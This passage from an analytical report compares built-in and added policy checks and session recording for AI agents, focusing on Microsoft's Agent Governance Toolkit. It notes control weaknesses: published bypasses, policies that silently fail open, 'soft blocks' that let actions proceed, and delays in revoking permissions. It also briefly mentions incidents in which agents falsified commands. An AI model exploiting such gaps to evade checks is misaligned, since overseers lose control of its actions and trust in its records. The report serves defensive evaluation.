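No investigator seems to have published a strict replay of these incidents, which would rerun the session's code with the recorded results. METR read transcripts. Anthropic came closer by restarting models partway through a session, which it sometimes calls replaying, but the models' responses after the restart were new, so these were live continuations. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check Anthropic's interpretation but wouldn't by itself let them rerun the harness.

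A replay of the Hugging Face break-in would be especially difficult. Hundreds of agents were reading each other's messages, so the replayer would need the order of events across all their sessions, but the records have estimated times and gaps. A replay also wouldn't expose a falsified command, because the replayer would return the false result recorded in the transcript. It would reproduce the agents' reasoning word for word, but that wouldn't help anyone decide whether to believe the reasoning.

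## Is it better to build these features in or add them later?

It is usually better to build recording in, because only the harness handles everything a replay needs. For policy checks, whether the agent can get around them matters much more than when they were added. The experiments that come closest to comparing the two approaches don't show that built-in checks work better.

### The case for building in

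An agent's tools can come from the harness, plugins, MCP servers or other agents. Jin and colleagues argue that without a common layer, the rules for these tools end up scattered across libraries, configuration files and unstated assumptions. A runtime with a built-in check can route every tool call through that check. If a developer at the shop adds an `issue_voucher` tool, the check applies to it immediately, whereas an existing wrapper around `issue_refund` would not.

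A built-in check can also read the session log. The shop's check needs the amount already refunded on each order, which the log contains. An added check may have to keep its own total, which can come to differ from the log. For example, if the added check counts £60 as soon as it allows a refund and the payment then fails, its total is already £60 when the agent tries again, so it blocks a refund that the customer never received. A check that used the log would find the failed payment there. A new harness uses the same log to resume after a crash, so the shop has only one history to keep correct.

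The third argument is that nobody can forget to install a built-in check. Suppose 40 teams at a company each build one agent, and each team has a 95% chance of installing an added check properly. The probability that all 40 do so is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and on average two agents run unchecked. The drawback is that all 40 agents would share a built-in check, so one fault in it would affect them all.

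### The case for adding on

A company with working agents may not want to rebuild them. It might run its refund agent on one framework and its warehouse agent on another, and rent a third from a supplier. If it relies on built-in checks, it has to maintain three versions of its rule against emailing customer data to outsiders. A gateway added later can apply one version to all three agents, provided their traffic goes through it.

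Adding the check also separates the checker from the builder. The team that builds the refund agent wants refunds to go through, so it has a reason to loosen the check, while a security team that runs the gateway does not. The shop can also switch frameworks and keep its gateway, or replace the gateway without changing the agent.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

The most fully documented added layer is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released as open source in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit attaches to the hooks that each framework already provides, such as LangChain's callback handlers, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. A week after the launch, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) reported adapters for more than 20 frameworks.

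When the agent proposes a tool call, the adapter passes it to a policy engine before the tool runs. The engine compares the call with patterns the customer has written, and a classifier estimates what the call is for, so that rewording a destructive request doesn't disguise it. The engine can block the call, require human approval, or lower the agent's trust score, which limits what the agent may do later. One of Microsoft's sample policies allows 100 calls a minute and requires two people to approve any deletion within half an hour.

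One of the two ways to run the toolkit is as middleware, inside the agent's own process. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) advertises this as needing "no sidecars, no proxies". This makes the toolkit easy to install, but NVIDIA considers running inside the agent's process a critical failure.

The alternative is a sidecar, a second container that runs beside the agent's container and communicates with it locally. Code in the agent's container can't simply edit the check. As with any gateway, the shop would still have to block every other route to the payment service.

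Microsoft advises developers in its launch post to "make security the default, not an add-on", meaning that its toolkit sits in the path of every action once installed. Microsoft rightly argues that optional security tends to go unused. But that argument also applies to the toolkit, which is itself an optional addition to other companies' frameworks.

### One policy for many frameworks

In June 2026, Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification, a part of the toolkit meant to make policies portable. It defines eight points at which a check can run: when the agent starts, on the user's input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, on the final output, and when the agent shuts down. A configuration file sets which policy applies at each point. In Microsoft's example, the same file blocks an email to an outside address whether the surrounding program is written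 in Python or runs on Node.

The specification doesn't store session history, so the host program has to supply a snapshot of everything the policy needs, including earlier tool calls and approvals. In the shop's case, the harness must report that it has already refunded £60 on order 4417. If it reports £0, the check will correctly apply the rule to the wrong figure and allow a second refund. Leaving the history to the runtime lets the design work with many runtimes, but the check is then only as reliable as the harness that supplies its facts. The shop could avoid relying on the harness for this figure by having its payment gateway look up the total itself.

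### How mature is it?

Microsoft released version 4.1.0 on 9 June 2026, according to its *Releases* page. The previous version, released eight days earlier, merged 45 Python packages into five. The old names still redirect to the new ones, but a company that had built on them had migration work to do.

The page also describes the toolkit's privilege rings, which are supposed to keep less trusted agents away from sensitive operations. In April, mosiddi wrote that an agent attempting an operation above its ring "gets blocked". The notes for version 3.6.0, dated 12 May, describe the rings as "previously stubs", or placeholder code, that now enforce real boundaries. Anyone who relied on the April description had less protection than they thought. Toyoda and colleagues required each control to refuse a test action before they measured it, and a buyer should do the same.

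The consultancy Rubinlake's assessment, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, found no cited production deployments, 265 open issues and one maintainer who had done most of the work. It also reports that outside testers published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit's enforcement, although they thought the architecture was sound in principle. Version 4.0.0 closed several authorisation bypasses, but Rubinlake still advises companies to assume the testers' findings apply until they have checked the exact version they use. It recommends a short trial on one agent that isn't critical, which seems right for a project this young.

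Rubinlake also doubts one supposed benefit of an added layer. Changing a rule in the toolkit means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result, so compliance staff still depend on engineers. The shop therefore gets a separate checker only if it gives someone outside the agent's team control of those files.

### What the toolkit doesn't do

The most serious limitation disclosed in Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, written before version 4.0.0, is that the toolkit allows every action if a developer adds it but forgets to load any policies. The dashboard still displays the agent as "governed". The toolkit does deny actions when a policy check hits an error, and it has a strict mode that denies anything no rule permits. The shop should turn on strict mode before anything else.

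The toolkit's log records what an agent attempted and whether policy allowed it, but not whether the action worked. If the payment service rejected a £60 refund, the shop's log might show only that the check had allowed it. To find out whether the customer got the money, the shop would need the tool's result or the payment service's statement.

The same document lists these gaps:

- The toolkit doesn't connect steps that are harmless separately, such as reading the customer list and then posting a message to a public channel.
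- An agent that receives an email credential for one task keeps it during the next, when it no longer needs it.
- Agents built with the Python kit have IDs that begin differently from those built with the TypeScript kit, so a rule written for one kind won't match the other.
- The toolkit doesn't isolate the agent from the operating system, and Microsoft recommends containers for that.

A runtime that never gives credentials to the agent, such as Anthropic's Managed Agents, avoids the second gap by design. An added layer can close this gap only if the customer lets it take over the credentials. Version 4.0.0 added features for supplying credentials on the agent's behalf, so the gap may have narrowed.

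The name of a setting can also mislead. The toolkit's "soft block" lets an action outside the agent's declared plan go ahead, and only lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert. Siddique's sample code uses this setting for an agent that can transfer funds. If the shop's system soft-blocked a £600 refund, the customer would still receive the money.

### What the latency figures measure

Microsoft advertises a delay below 0.1 milliseconds for at least 99% of checks, and *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, gives a median of 0.012 milliseconds for a single rule. Both figures cover only the evaluation of fixed rules. When several agents exchange messages over a network, Microsoft lists further delays:

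| Step | Typical delay | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| evaluating the rules | under 0.1 ms | every action |
| looking up a trust score | under 1 ms | messages between agents |
| verifying a signature | 1–3 ms | messages between agents |
| network round trip | 1–10 ms | agents on different machines |
| first handshake | 10–50 ms | first message between two agents |

By these figures, a message between agents that already know each other takes at most about 14 milliseconds longer, and a first message could take about 64 milliseconds longer. Microsoft itself summarizes the added time as 5 to 50 milliseconds. These delays would matter little to the shop, whose model takes about three seconds to respond. A check that queries the order database will take longer than one that only compares numbers it already has, and a check that waits for two employees can take half an hour.

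maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* repeats Microsoft's claim that agents broke policy in 26.67% of tests when only the prompt stated the rules, and in 0.00% when the toolkit enforced them. This supports enforcing rules over stating them in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the checks should be built in or added later, because either kind could have produced the 0.00% result.

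### What the platforms supply

The large agent platforms differ in how many of these features they include. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, has guardrails for an agent's input and output, and Google's Agent Development Kit accepts plugins. Microsoft's toolkit can be added to both kits because they have these built-in hooks.

A hook only gives the shop somewhere to put its refund rule. Microsoft writes that guardrails tied to one framework, including OpenAI's and its own in Semantic Kernel, "get the shape right but stop short", because a company has to rewrite its policy for each framework it uses. Microsoft was promoting an alternative when it wrote this, but the problem is real for a company with several frameworks. The hook's position also matters, because a check that ran only on the input and the final output would examine the customer's message and the closing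 email, but not the refund in between.

OpenAI's after-the-fact traces cannot replace a session log for record-keeping. Anyone choosing between OpenAI's and Google's platforms should ask whether a stored session contains the exact model input or only the conversation, whether resuming it repeats any tool calls, who can export it, and when the vendor deletes it.

Other vendors supply different parts:

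| Platform | What it records | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | the session's events, until the customer deletes the session | a vault and proxy that keep credentials for MCP tools away from the agent |
| Amazon's AgentCore | authorised requests and their results, as a history for its rules | a policy check at the gateway to the tools |
| NVIDIA's OpenShell | outbound connections, and whether policy allowed them | the kernel, and a supervisor outside the agent's process |
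| Microsoft Foundry | invocations, errors, delays and token use, among other things | limits on tools and outbound connections, and guardrails |

These records aren't interchangeable. Nobody could replay the kettle session from a list of connections, for example.

Microsoft also argues for the opposite approach with Foundry, its platform for building and running agents. In November 2026, the company wrote that Foundry's governance is "built into the platform, not bolted on after agents reach production". Imam (2026) explains in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* that a customer can apply a policy on outbound connections to an agent hosted by Foundry, watch the agent's calls in audit mode and then enforce the policy.

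The two approaches already overlap. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* describes a policy engine that underlies Foundry's guardrails and also works with other frameworks and other companies' clouds. That engine would be built in for agents in Foundry and added on for agents elsewhere.

Other software companies are bundling controls too. In October, GitHub made a local sandbox for its Copilot agent generally available at no extra cost, with restrictions that developers can't weaken. In *Governance Is Getting Bundled Too. Your Evidence Shouldn't Be*, Lee (2026) would rather use a well-supported control like this than maintain another version of it. Avoiding that maintenance is probably the best reason for a small company to choose built-in controls.

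### Is built-in better in practice?

An ideal experiment would run the same agent on the same tasks with the same rules, once with a check built into the runtime and once with a check added later. It would also measure what happens when developers add a tool or upgrade the framework. The closest studies all change something else too.

Sistla and colleagues found in tests that Tether, which watches commands from outside the agent, blocked more attacks than Auto Mode, Claude Code's built-in judge. An added control can therefore outperform a built-in one. But Tether applies fixed rules while Auto Mode relies on a model's judgment, so the result is weak evidence that adding a control is better than building it in.

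The checks, or gates, that Reddy and colleagues added helped in the simulated airline, whose tools didn't enforce company policy, but not in the simulated shop, whose tools already did. This suggests that an added check does little when a tool already enforces the same rule reliably.

The evidence on recording is mixed. The work of adding checkpoints to existing systems for *DoVer* is a reason to build them in early. But Dai and colleagues had to add a recorder to find the gaps in SWE-agent's built-in log. A company that wants replay should build the recorder in, and one that has to convince outsiders should also add a second recorder that the harness can't write to.

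The remaining support for building these features in consists mostly of arguments about architecture. Jin and colleagues compare Agentao with other systems by the functions each provides, and say the comparison isn't meant to rank performance. Microsoft's statement about Foundry is a vendor's description of its own product. The arguments about a single path and shared state are still sound, but they describe what a good runtime could do, and a buyer has to check whether a particular runtime does it.

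### When the built-in control is weaker

A check inside the harness has the same weaknesses as the harness. By Toyoda and colleagues' count, a check in the kernel can cover most of the paths that harness permissions leave open, even if the agent's developers didn't plan for it.

Built-in permissions can also be slow to change. In *Five Questions, Five Drills* (2026), Wiggers built a small insurance-claims agent on Microsoft's cloud and tested whether each limit was enforced by the platform, by parts that the customer has to connect, or by the customer's own code. The model declined a request to open a salary file. That proved little, since a different prompt might have worked, so Wiggers tried to read the file directly, and the storage service denied access.

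Wiggers then withdrew the agent's permission to read the claims while the agent was running. The agent kept trying every ten seconds, and six more reads succeeded before the storage service refused one, 60 seconds after the permission was withdrawn. This was a single run, but Microsoft says such changes can take up to ten minutes to take effect. If the shop withdrew a refund agent's permission in the same way, the agent could keep issuing refunds in the meantime.

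Wiggers concludes that a company can stop an agent at once only if it has a control in the path of the agent's requests. In this setup, every model call went through a gateway with a list of disabled agents. If an operator added an agent to the list, the gateway would refuse its next model call. That wouldn't cancel a tool call already under way, so the shop would also want a switch at the payment gateway.

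### Lock-in

A policy written in an open language may still need changes before it works on another system. The shop's refund rule for AgentCore is written in Cedar, which anyone can use, but it refers to Amazon's types of user and gateway. To move it, somebody would have to rewrite those references and make sure the new system supplied the customer's account status in a form the rule could use.

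The Agent Control Specification is supposed to solve this. Microsoft (2026) says that it "travels with the agent", without tying customers to one vendor or infrastructure. In an early sign of support outside Microsoft, the security company Geordie says that customers can enforce a policy through its own product, Beam, or export it in a compatible format. But this is a partner's statement, and it doesn't test whether a working system can be moved. Any new host would also have to supply the same facts in its snapshots.

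Records are harder to move to a new tool than rules are. Lee wants a company's evidence to survive a change of tools, and common formats help with that. Microsoft says its toolkit keeps policies and logs in standard formats and that its core doesn't depend on Microsoft's cloud. But replaying a log, unlike reading it, requires the harness version that produced it. If a vendor runs the harness on its own servers, a departing customer can export the messages and tool results but probably can't take the harness. The shop could still read what happened to the kettle customer, but it couldn't run the session's code again. It should export its records regularly and ask for the right to have old sessions replayed.

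Added layers can lock customers in too. A company with hundreds of rules and adapters for one toolkit has to keep up with that toolkit's changes. Because Microsoft's toolkit is open source, a customer could keep using an old version, but would then have to fix security flaws itself.

### When one company supplies the model, the check and the record

A company that sells an agent earns money when the agent works and loses customers when a check interrupts it too often. If the same company supplies the policy check, it decides how many harmful actions to let through in exchange for fewer interruptions. If it also keeps the record, it controls much of the evidence about whether it chose well. This conflict of interest exists even if the company is honest. Anthropic published Auto Mode's miss rate alongside its false denials, but customers still depend on Anthropic to measure and report both.

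The incidents of 2026 show why outside evidence matters. METR needed the agents' message board to find out how incomplete OpenAI's first set of transcripts was. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its July judgement of its own incidents, but a customer who had relied on that judgement would have had too favourable a view of the models for two months.

There is also a technical reason to keep the judge independent of the agent. If both are versions of the same model, the same misleading text may fool both. A fixed rule, such as a limit on refunds, avoids this problem no matter who wrote it. A judge from another vendor might make different mistakes, though models from different companies can still share weaknesses.

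Independence also has disadvantages. The model's developer can examine raw reasoning and internal activity that no outside gateway receives, and it can fix a fault through training. Sellers of added controls also gain when customers think agents are dangerous and built-in checks inadequate. Microsoft sells an agent platform and supplies an added layer, so it benefits from arguments for either approach. It hopes to hand the toolkit to a foundation, but Rubinlake found that this hadn't happened yet. A foundation would govern the code, but whoever ran the check would still decide which rules to load.

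The shop can divide the work without a neutral supplier. The agent's vendor can run the harness and write the session log, while the shop runs the gateway that limits refunds and holds the payment credentials. The payment service keeps its own statement of what it paid. This division removes the vendor's conflict of interest over refunds but not the shop's. If the bank asks about the refunds in March, the bank should therefore get the statement directly from the payment service.
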